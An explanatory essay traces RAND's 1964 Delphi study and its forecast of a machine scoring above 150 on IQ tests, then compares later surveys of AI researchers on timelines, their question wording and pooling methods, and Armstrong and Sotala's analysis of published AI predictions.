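# Olaf Helmer's Delphi method and the forecasting of AI timelines

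## What is the Delphi method, and what did the 1964 study predict about intelligent machines?

The Delphi method polls experts anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds the organisers show the panel a summary of its answers, so that members can reconsider before they reply again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked largely for the US Air Force, developed the method in the 1950s and early 1960s. It became widely known through one study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician, and Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, published in September 1964. Gordon and Helmer (1964) used six panels of experts to forecast science, technology and world affairs up to fifty years ahead. They asked one panel when a machine would be able to score above 150 on standard IQ tests, and the median of its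 final answers was 1990.

### Why RAND wanted a substitute for the committee

Helmer left his native Germany for Britain in 1934 and moved to the United States in 1937. His interest in expert opinion grew out of the philosophical question of how much anyone can know about the future. In "On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences" (1959), he and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that rational prediction is possible even in fields without well-tested laws, and that an expert's judgement can count as evidence in those fields if researchers collect it methodically.

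Gordon and Helmer pointed out that governments already plan ten to fifty years ahead when they buy weapons, build up school systems or rebuild cities. No tested theory covers periods that long, so planners rely on somebody's intuition, whether they admit it or not. Gordon and Helmer argued that planners may as well gather that intuition systematically, from people who know the field. They claimed only that "any improvement in reliability, however slight", would be worth having.

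The usual way to pool such judgement is to have the experts meet as a committee. Gordon and Helmer objected that in a committee a fluent speaker can win support for a weak case, people dislike retreating from positions they have taken in public, and a visible majority sways others. Psychologists had also found that the member who talks most tends to sway a small group, and that influence over the group does not correlate significantly with competence in the problem. Helmer and Norman Dalkey, a colleague at RAND, had described the alternative a year earlier in "An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts" (1963). They recounted a trial in which a small panel estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount.

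Helmer and Gordon used "forecasting" to mean mapping possible futures and "predicting" to mean naming a single one, and Helmer did not regard the study's results as prophecy. In his talk *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) emphasized the role of forecasts in shaping society and offered his specific forecasts for the year 2000 mainly as illustrations.

### How a panel works

Members of a Delphi panel never meet, and each fills in a questionnaire without knowing who gave which answer. The organisers then send out a new questionnaire with controlled feedback, a summary of the group's answers and some members' reasons for them. The organisers decide what goes into the summary, which presents the arguments without the панel members' names or rhetoric. Members may then revise their estimates. The organisers report a statistic of the individual answers, so the panel doesn't have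 to agree on a common text.

The 1964 study summarized forecasts of dates by their median and quartile range. Each respondent had a 50% year, the year by which they thought an event had an even chance of having happened. The median is the middle of these years when they are put in order. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartile range was 1972 to 1988, meaning that a quarter of the respondents had a 50% year before 1972 and a quarter had one after 1988. A median can still be meaningful when some respondents answer "never", but an average cannot. The quartile range measures disagreement between respondents, so it could be narrow even if every respondent was very unsure.

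In the third questionnaire, the organisers printed the emerging consensus beside an item and asked members whose dates fell well outside it to explain why. Members who agreed with the consensus only had to give a year. In the fourth, the organisers showed the majority opinion beside the minority's reasons and asked for estimates again.

### The 1964 panels

Gordon and Helmer chose six subjects: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff and 7 were RAND consultants. The 40 outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the mathematician Richard Hamming. Engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians made up well over half of the total, and the published breakdown by profession has no heading for computing.

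Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, members named developments they thought possible within fifty years. The organisers listed these, and in the second questionnaire asked each member to divide 100 percentage points among a series of future periods for each development. From the answers, they calculated the year by which the member thought the development had a 50% chance of having happened. In later questionnaires, they asked for that year directly, along with the year by which the member would be 90% confident.

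### From "significant intelligence" to an IQ of 150

One of the automation panel's suggestions was "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the second questionnaire included it in those words. The upper quartile of the replies was "never", so about a quarter of the respondents gave no date for the event. The science panel had an almost identical item on its list, and the organisers recorded a consensus there that the event was decades away, if it ever came.

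In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer changed the question to ask about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the fourth, they added a note defining "comprehends" behaviouristically, as the ability to respond to questions printed in English and perhaps accompanied by diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartile range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. They included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in their closing sketch of the world in 2000.

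They offered this sequence as an example of how clearer wording can improve consensus, but admitted that they could not show a general pattern of success. The example is weak because too many things changed at once. As well as clarifying the item, the move to an IQ score replaced the original event with a more modest one, since a machine might do brilliantly on a test designed for people and still be far from the most significant intelligence on earth. The behaviourist note also let respondents name a year even if they believed that no machine could ever understand anything.

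As part of the feedback before the last round, the panel read a minority opinion that the machine would arrive within twenty years because problems such as general pattern recognition would have been solved by then. The median then moved five years in that direction. The panel's membership also changed between rounds. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in the second round, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth, so at least 9 of the final 19 respondents had not taken part in the second. Of everyone who served on the panel, 42% answered only one questionnaire and about 15% answered all four.

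To separate these influences, the organisers would have had to keep the old wording for some respondents, or put the new wording to people who had seen no feedback. They did neither. The same problem affected the science panel's median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs, which went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds as the wording changed. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that sharper questions had helped to narrow the ranges, and they were even less certain about what had moved the medians.

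### How far opinions converged

Gordon and Helmer compared the spread of early and late answers to repeated questions. Across the science, automation, space and weapons panels, the final quartile range was typically about 5/8 as wide as the original. The automation panel converged least, with a median ratio of 0.73, compared with 0.60 to 0.63 for the other three.

Those ratios cover only the items the organisers chose to ask again. They had dropped others that they thought relatively unimportant and that had drawn widely differing initial answers, and they conceded that they could not guess how opinion on these would have developed. Panellists still disagreed on some items after the final round. The automation panel's final estimates for a direct link between the human brain and a computer that would extend a person's intelligence had a median of 2010 and a quartile range of 1985 to 2600.

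Convergence also does not show that a panel is getting closer to the truth, and RAND and its critics later ran experiments on whether it does. Members of a Delphi panel avoid the pressure of a meeting, but they still learn what the majority thinks, and Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that this exerts a milder, anonymous pressure. They left it to future research to determine how much of the convergence came from pressure and how much from good arguments.

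They did find a regularity in the spread that remained. For events with a median date no later than 2020, the quartile range was on average about as long as the time from the present to the median, and the median lay about a third of the way through the range. If the median is *x* years from now, the range therefore runs from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years from now.

For the IQ item, *x* is 1990 − 1964 = 26, so the rule gives a range of about 17 to 43 years ahead, or roughly 1981 to 2007. The panel's range, 1984 to 2000, was 16 years long, so its members agreed more closely about this machine than panels usually did about events that far away. A companion rule was that the year by which respondents felt 90% sure was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. For a 50% year of 1990, that gives about 2011.

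### The authors' caveats and the later record

Gordon and Helmer criticized their own study. They thought that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that some asked for the exact date of something bound to happen gradually. The panels covered such wide fields that guesses by less informed members had diluted the specialists' answers. Their preferred remedy was to have respondents rate their own competence on each question. They accepted in part the complaint that relying on the median works against a lone dissenter who turns out to be right, since they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority opinions. They also wrote that a method that starts from what experts can already imagine cannot hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

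Some of these faults were easier to fix than others. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper defending such exercises, proposes judging a forecast by how well it helps people distinguish genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. An ambiguous question adds avoidable uncertainty and makes the answer harder to check afterwards. When Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, examined the track record of old long-range forecasts, he found it hard to learn much from them. One reason, he explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), is that forecasters often stated them too imprecisely for anyone to judge. For example, the automation panel dated the "widespread use" of automatic decision-making in management and national planning to 1979, but no one can say what would have counted as widespread.

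In a short look back at the study published by RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) found that many of the forecasts had come true, and mentioned automated translation, grammar assistants and the loss of some jobs to robots. That assessment is generous because it leaves out the dates and quantities. Gordon and Helmer's sketch of the world in 1984 included automatic translating machines, but usable translation software reached the general public around the turn of the century, and fluent translation came later. The panel also expected the automation of office work and services to displace 25% of the work force, with a median date in the 1970s, which is a much larger change than the loss of some jobs. Its median date for international agreements guaranteeing the world's population a minimum standard of living from the proceeds of automation was 2024, and that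 year passed without any such agreement.

The population panel underestimated growth, an error that did not come from optimism about technology. It deliberately stayed well below a straight extrapolation of past growth and expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. It thought there might be 8 billion by 2100, but Bauman notes that the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

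The IQ item is easier to score than most of the items around it because it was reworded to name a kind of test and a threshold, though the same rewording spoiled it as evidence about feedback. The forecast was far too early. The panel's median year was 1990, 26 years away, and the event took more than twice that long. No machine had met the threshold by the upper quartile of 2000 either, or by 2007 and 2011, the later dates that follow from the study's two rules of thumb. Programs that could solve one type of test puzzle existed long before then, but machines that could read and answer a wide range of printed questions in English, including diagrams, arrived only with the large language models of the 2020s.

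## What did later surveys of AI researchers keep from Delphi, and what did they drop?

The RAND panels were mostly engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians. In the early 1970s, other organisers began asking similar questions of people who worked on AI. Four researchers in California ran a Delphi study, and at about the same time Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, ran a simple opinion poll. The large surveys that people now quote for AI timelines descend from Michie's poll. Their organisers, like those of the 1964 study, ask many experts for the year by which they think an event is 50% likely, and publish a pooled date. But they dropped the repeated rounds, so the experts no longer exchange reasons.

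### A Delphi study of AI experts

In 1973, Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of the Lockheed Research Laboratory and Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute published *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, which they described as a Delphi study. They asked 41 AI experts to estimate dates for a set of imagined products over three rounds, with anonymous answers and controlled feedback.

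The four published the panel's predicted dates in IEEE Spectrum (1974). The experts expected prototypes of a system that recognises people by voice, fingerprint or face by the late 1970s. For about 1980 they expected factory robots with eye–hand coordination, an automatic medical diagnostician, a machine that takes spoken orders for goods, and a game player that could learn a new game the way a person does. They expected robot tutors in the early 1980s and, by the middle of that decade, computer-controlled artificial organs and a typewriter that took dictation at normal speed with no more errors than a human typist.

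Some of these forecasts were reasonable. General Motors had already demonstrated a machine that used vision to mount wheels on a hub, so a factory robot that could see would not take much more work. The voice typewriter came about thirty years later than forecast, since speech recognition software did not match professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls until the later 2010s.

The *Spectrum* article cites nothing by Helmer. Its connection to RAND was through Delphi specialists at the Institute for the Future in Menlo Park, who tried out the draft questionnaire and suggested changes. Andrew Lipinski, who worked there, supplied a technique for calibrating the answers. Both Lipinski and Helmer appear in the institute's list of early publications.

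Firschein and his three co-authors needed the calibration because they had tried having respondents rate their own competence, as Gordon and Helmer recommended, and it had worked badly. True experts rated themselves modestly and novices overrated themselves, so the ratings bunched around "moderately expert". The researchers concluded that this gave novices' answers too much weight, and they knew of no valid way to correct for it.

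They also changed where the questions came from. In 1964 the panel members had proposed the developments in the first round. The 1973 team drew up the product list from its own survey of the field and presented a first version, with 21 products, to a workshop of engineers. The questions were better defined as a result, but the panel mostly estimated dates for products the organisers had already thought of.

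Answering three rounds took each expert about five hours. According to IEEE Spectrum, some who disliked the approach filled in the forms half-heartedly because they did not think it was worth the effort to argue. The organisers learned more by interviewing the experts after a round, when they made comments that they would not have written down.

### The opinion poll and its descendants

Michie wrote his questionnaire for a conference on the social implications of machine intelligence, held at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) found from archival records that Michie gave each participant two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. In between, the ten participants argued face to face, which Delphi was meant to replace, though answering twice is a little like two rounds of Delphi. Michie then put the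 same questions once to a larger group and published the results in 1973. He called this an opinion poll and cited neither Helmer nor any other work on Delphi.

Accounts differ on how many people answered Michie's poll. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, gives 67 in its summary, *Michie Survey*, while its founder, Katja Grace (2015), gives 63 in *Michie and overoptimism*. Michie himself referred to "sixty-seven British and American computer scientists", so 67 is right for the whole poll. The lower figure may be the number who answered the question about human-level machines. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the answers to that question as percentages of 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25, but these add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

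Respondents estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level", choosing from 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Muehlhauser (2016), using a table from Firschein et al. (1973), puts the split at 27% for twenty years or less, 32% for twenty to fifty, and 42% for more than fifty. The median answer was therefore fifty years, or 2022. Grace points out that, with so few options, someone who thought thirty-five years likely might have rounded up. Even so, these computer scientists expected a longer wait than the RAND panel, whose median for a high-IQ machine had been 26 years away. Part of the difference must come from the question, since passing an IQ test is less demanding than having adult human intelligence.

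Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

Later readers confused Michie's poll with the Delphi study by Firschein and his co-authors, who had reprinted the poll in their paper about the study. Grace found that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's dataset of AI predictions apparently counted Michie's poll twice, the second time under Firschein and Coles.

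Müller and Bostrom's list of earlier work begins with Michie's poll and does not mention the 1964 study. They tried to word their own questions so that readers could compare the results. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a web questionnaire to four groups. To get a high response rate, they asked only four questions on the subject and three about the respondent.

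| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
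| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on the second group, which supplied 42% of the replies. Its members believed AI research should aim at general intelligence and had just attended meetings that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later. For all respondents, the median year was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

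Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages, whereas Gordon and Helmer had counted them when working out medians and quartiles. The omission hardly matters for the 50% year, where 7 people ticked "never", but it matters more for the 90% year, where 28 did. Some respondents also gave reasons. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* prints remarks by named researchers, such as Bart Selman's view that large datasets and faster processors were speeding up the field. These remarks appeared with the results, too late for other respondents to take them into account.

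The AI Impacts surveys follow directly from this poll. They use the term HLMI, ask about the same three probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and tell respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which is Müller and Bostrom's wording. Their definition is stricter, though, because HLMI must do every task better and more cheaply than people. The list of previous surveys of AI experts in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* starts in 2009 and includes neither of the Delphi studies. Gordon and Helmer had also asked for the years by which events would reach 50% and 90% probability, but nothing in these papers indicates that anyone took the idea from them.

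| Year of survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% year | Full automation of labour, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the organisers approached authors from two machine learning conferences. For the 2023 survey, they expanded to six publication venues and, after a pilot study, offered everyone $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 15% response rate from 18,459 working addresses. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as authors in general. Grace and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025, two years after respondents had answered, and reported no later round.

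### What changing the question does to the date

The two right-hand columns of that table are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the same is true of every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI. But in the 2023 survey, the pooled date for full automation was 69 years after the one for HLMI, and the gap was even wider in the two earlier surveys.

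AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to the HLMI question and 774 others to the question about labour, so no respondent had to contradict themselves to produce this result. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar views on average, which leaves the questions as the source of the difference.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour differ by decades. They point out two differences between the questions besides the switch from tasks to occupations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. And before respondents forecast full automation of labour, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. The missing instruction seems too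 small a change to explain a gap of decades, unless respondents thought science was quite likely to collapse. The preliminary questions are a more plausible explanation because they make people picture specific jobs that are hard to automate, while "every task" stays abstract. The organisers could test both ideas by giving the instruction and the preliminary questions to random halves of each group.

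A second wording effect is smaller but still substantial. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It asked the rest for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34.

This matters for the 1964 study, whose organisers asked for probabilities in the second questionnaire and for years from the third onward. If the RAND panels reacted as AI researchers do now, that switch would have made some forecast dates earlier, on top of the effects of feedback and of rewording the IQ item. Everyone on a panel got the same form at the same time, so the effect of the switch cannot be separated from the others. The main advance of the AI Impacts surveys over Delphi as RAND practised it is that they randomly assign respondents to different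 versions of the questions.

### Two ways of pooling dates

Gordon and Helmer pooled their forecasts by taking the median of the 50% years. Grace and colleagues pool whole curves. They take the three pairs of years and probabilities that a respondent gave and fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, with no probability before the present and a long tail into the future. The fitted curve, *F*ᵢ(*t*), is respondent *i*'s probability that the event will have happened within *t* years. They then average the curves of all *n* respondents at each point in time:

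*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The pooled 50% year is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches one half.

The two methods can give different dates from the same answers. Suppose three respondents in 2023, Ann, Ben and Cleo, give 50% years that are 15, 20 and 190 years away. Suppose also that each has the simplest kind of gamma curve, *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years to that person's 50% year. The 1964 method takes the middle answer, Ben's, and so gives 20 years, or 2043.

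By 2043, the date the first method gives, Ann's curve has reached 60%, Ben's 50% and Cleo's 7%, an average of only 39%. The average reaches 50% after 30 years, when the three stand at 75%, 65% and 10%, so the second method gives 2053, ten years later than the first. Ann expects the machine soon but is unsure. The average includes her doubt and Cleo's near-certainty that nothing will happen for decades, both of which the median leaves out.

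Averaging the curves can also give an earlier date than taking the median. If Ann, Ben and Cleo put their 50% years 15, 100 and 120 years away, the median would be 100 years. The averaged curve would reach 50% after about 54 years, because by then Ann's probability would be 92%, Ben's 31% and Cleo's 27%.

Dates from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is a median, while AI Impacts' 2047 comes from an averaged curve and also uses a stricter definition. Averaging may also explain some of the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour, if a minority of respondents put full automation centuries away. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but an average can reach 10% that early because a few respondents are confident, even if most give HLMI almost no chance by then.

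### One round or several

Because they ran only a single round, the organisers could ask far more people. The RAND automation panel ended with 19 respondents, too few to divide into groups. With thousands of respondents, AI Impacts could randomly vary the wording of its questions and compare groups. In all three of its surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

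A large sample also narrows the range of error around the pooled forecast, which is easy to mistake for agreement. In 2023 the range narrowed because there were more respondents, whereas in a Delphi study it narrows because members move towards each other. Grace and colleagues warn that individual forecasts had not converged in the 2023 survey.

The other advantage of a single-round survey is that respondents answer independently. They don't see the majority's answer before giving their own, so they don't face the mild pressure that Gordon and Helmer worried about. Outside events can still influence many of them at once. The pooled date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years after the launch of ChatGPT, when the whole field had watched the same events.

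Gordon and Helmer could go back to their respondents and ask for reasons, but organisers who stop after one round cannot. AI Impacts found a gap of decades between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions, and had no second questionnaire in which to show each group the other's date and ask for an explanation. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a later survey of machine learning researchers, did return to some of the 2016 respondents. The year by which their pooled forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a group. The purpose of returning to them was to track opinion over time, not to have experts test each other's arguments.

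| Design | Panel | Anonymity | Rounds | Controlled feedback | Reasons | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | 82 people on six panels, about half of them RAND staff or consultants | Yes | 4 | Yes | Members with outlying dates explained them, and the panel read the minority's case | Median of 50% years |
| Michie's poll, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Only totals published | 1 | None | None published | Number choosing each option |
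| Firschein and colleagues, 1973 | 41 AI experts | Yes | 3 | Yes | Written comments, and interviews after a round | Group response, with an attempt to calibrate for expertise |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Answers published as group figures, some comments under names | 1 | None | Comments published with the results | Median and mean |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six publication venues | Anonymised answers published | 1 | None | None exchanged | Average of fitted curves |

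## What did Armstrong and Sotala find about AI predictions, and does the 1964 forecast fit?

Helmer, Michie and the later survey organisers asked people for dates, but many published predictions about AI were volunteered in books, articles or interviews. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied a collection made up mostly of such volunteered predictions. They tested the folklore that AI is always 15 to 25 years away and that people expect it just before their own deaths. They found some support for the first claim and none for the second. They also reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, but this result later turned out to come from a misread spreadsheet.

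### Ninety-five predictions, one date each

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature back to 1950. They collected 257 predictions about AI, including philosophical arguments that it is impossible. Armstrong and Sotala could treat 95 of these as timeline predictions.

Few of the 95 predictions gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. For a range he took the midpoint, and for a group of experts he took the median expert's date. If someone gave a date only for partial AI, or only for superintelligent AI, he used that date unadjusted. He published the results in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged readers to work out their own dates. The list includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he classified as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood by.

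Some phrases were ambiguous. "Within thirty years" could mean thirty years from now, or a range from now until then, with a midpoint of fifteen years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that using the midpoint could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same. The midpoint rule could also produce some of the clustering that Armstrong and Sotala were looking for, since it can turn "within forty years" into twenty.

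### Why they expected experts to do badly

Before looking at the dates, Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research into when expert judgement works. Experts tend to do well when a task is repetitive, feedback comes quickly and the problem can be broken into parts. They tend to do badly when a problem is one-off, gives no feedback and can only be analysed subjectively. Predicting the arrival of AI clearly meets one of the conditions for good judgement, since people expect some errors. But the feedback is very poor, because nobody has built the machine and most forecasters never find out how good their guesses are.

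Delphi does not fix this problem. Panel members learn what the others think through its controlled feedback, but experts improve by seeing how their predictions turn out. A member of the 1964 automation panel had to wait until 1990 to learn that the median date for a high-IQ machine was wrong.

Experts can still break the problem into parts, or make interim predictions and check them, but Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many did neither. Others argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. They treated AI as a matter of "grind", meaning steady work and money, and people forecast that kind of progress fairly well. If AI also needs new ideas, predicting when it will arrive is more like guessing when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

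The argument gives a reason to distrust the dates but does not measure how far off they will be. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group, makes this point, noting that the list of conditions does not show how much harder AI is to predict than other things.

### The cluster around twenty years

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 labelled as non-expert.

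Some predictions would fall in that band by chance. If predictions thinned out with distance, so that the share within *t* years was 1 − 2^(−*t*/30) and half lay within thirty years, the band would hold about 15% of them. It actually held 34 of 95, or 36%, so predictions do seem to cluster there, even if the midpoint rule created part of the cluster. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. One suggested motive is that a forecast of about twenty years makes the forecaster's work seem relevant, but nobody can prove it wrong during the forecaster's career.

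The Maes-Garreau law is the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The law also implies that older people would predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait in its edited version of the dataset.

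### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts is not valid. The public dataset does not record who is an expert. It does label how each person arrived at a date, and one of the labels is "expert authority". AI Impacts noticed that exactly 62 predictions have this label and 33 do not, which matches the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been a mistake.

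"Expert authority" seems to cover experts who gave a date without further reasons, and also non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who argued from a model of hardware progress would therefore have counted as a non-expert. The classification put Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, among the non-experts and the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. By then, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated the erroneous finding.

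For the correction, Armstrong compared four groups that AI Impacts had sorted by occupation.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The evidence for this is very thin for AI researchers outside AGI. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 27% of these researchers' predictions in that range would be 6 out of 22, and the thinning-out curve would put about 5 there anyway. The preference is much clearer among AGI researchers and futurists. People may join those groups because they already expect AI soon. AGI researchers may also know something that others don't. We can't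 tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

### Do old failures discredit new predictions?

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. Their predicted times until AI were distributed much like those in the full set, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably had the same errors.

According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, this inference does not account for a selection effect, which arises because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year sets and one of the thirty-year sets. Half of the failures would be ten-year predictions, though these made up only a third of all predictions. If people's forecasting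 habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should tend to be shorter than the full set. A close match therefore suggests that those habits had changed.

AI Impacts avoided this problem by comparing predictions from before and after 2000 directly. It found similar waiting times, although most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. People might be ignoring the evidence and choosing a comfortable number of years, but a reasonable person can also repeat the same number. Someone who thinks AI has the same small chance of arriving each year, with a 50% chance within twenty years, should still say "twenty years" after a decade without it. This justification weakens with time, because the same assumption gives only a one-in-eight chance of sixty years passing without AI.

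### Did AI researchers always say "twenty years"?

Some early researchers were optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. But Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, concluded that people often exaggerate the hype of the period. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, in *Life* magazine as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

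After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The search behind the dataset found only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in a narrow field.

Grace replied to the claim by citing Michie's poll, in which the median answer was fifty years. The poll had 63 respondents on this question, and the dataset contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Armstrong's rule for groups reduced the 63 answers to one date, which counted as much as a single journalist's guess. If each answer had counted separately, the poll would have supplied 85% of the pre-1980 predictions. The single date also hides how much the respondents disagreed.

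AI Impacts edited its dataset to remove survey summaries, duplicates and entries that it thought came from biased sampling. Of the 65 predictions left, six were from before 1980. All six predicted a wait shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The early public statements therefore look optimistic, but the much larger poll from the same era does not.

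### Why surveys give later dates

People who volunteer a prediction are an unusual group. Grace observes in the reading-group notes that they tend not to write books saying nothing exciting will happen for a while. A survey also reaches people who expect a long wait and would never have raised the subject.

AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three surveys gave median dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the statements' range. AI Impacts put the typical difference at about a decade, though it matched the groups only loosely. The real gap may be larger, because someone who thinks AI likely by 2020 may say only that it will exist by 2060, and the dataset then records 2060. Many survey respondents instead had to give the year by which they thought AI was 50% likely.

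Collecting predictions from other networks of people might also have produced quite different dates. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created.

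The data leave out people who thought AI impossible, since they gave no date. In *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier analysis of the same data, Armstrong noted that no prediction made before the 1990s was for a date more than fifty years ahead. He explained that sceptics in the early decades tended to say "never", while later ones were more likely to say "in a century or two".

### Where the 1964 forecast belongs

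Armstrong and Sotala do not mention Helmer, Gordon or Delphi in their paper's text or references. The RAND study is probably not in the original dataset either, since Grace's account of the early entries mentions only two surveys, Michie's poll and an accidental duplicate of it. Muehlhauser calls the RAND study "perhaps the most celebrated early Delphi study" but treats Michie's poll as the earliest survey of experts on human-level AI.

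Leaving the study out is reasonable because scoring above 150 on an IQ test falls well short of human-level AI. Armstrong's rules might still have allowed it as a group's prediction of partial AI. The entry would have been the panel's final median of 1990, which was 26 years after the 1964 study and one year outside the band of 16 to 25 years.

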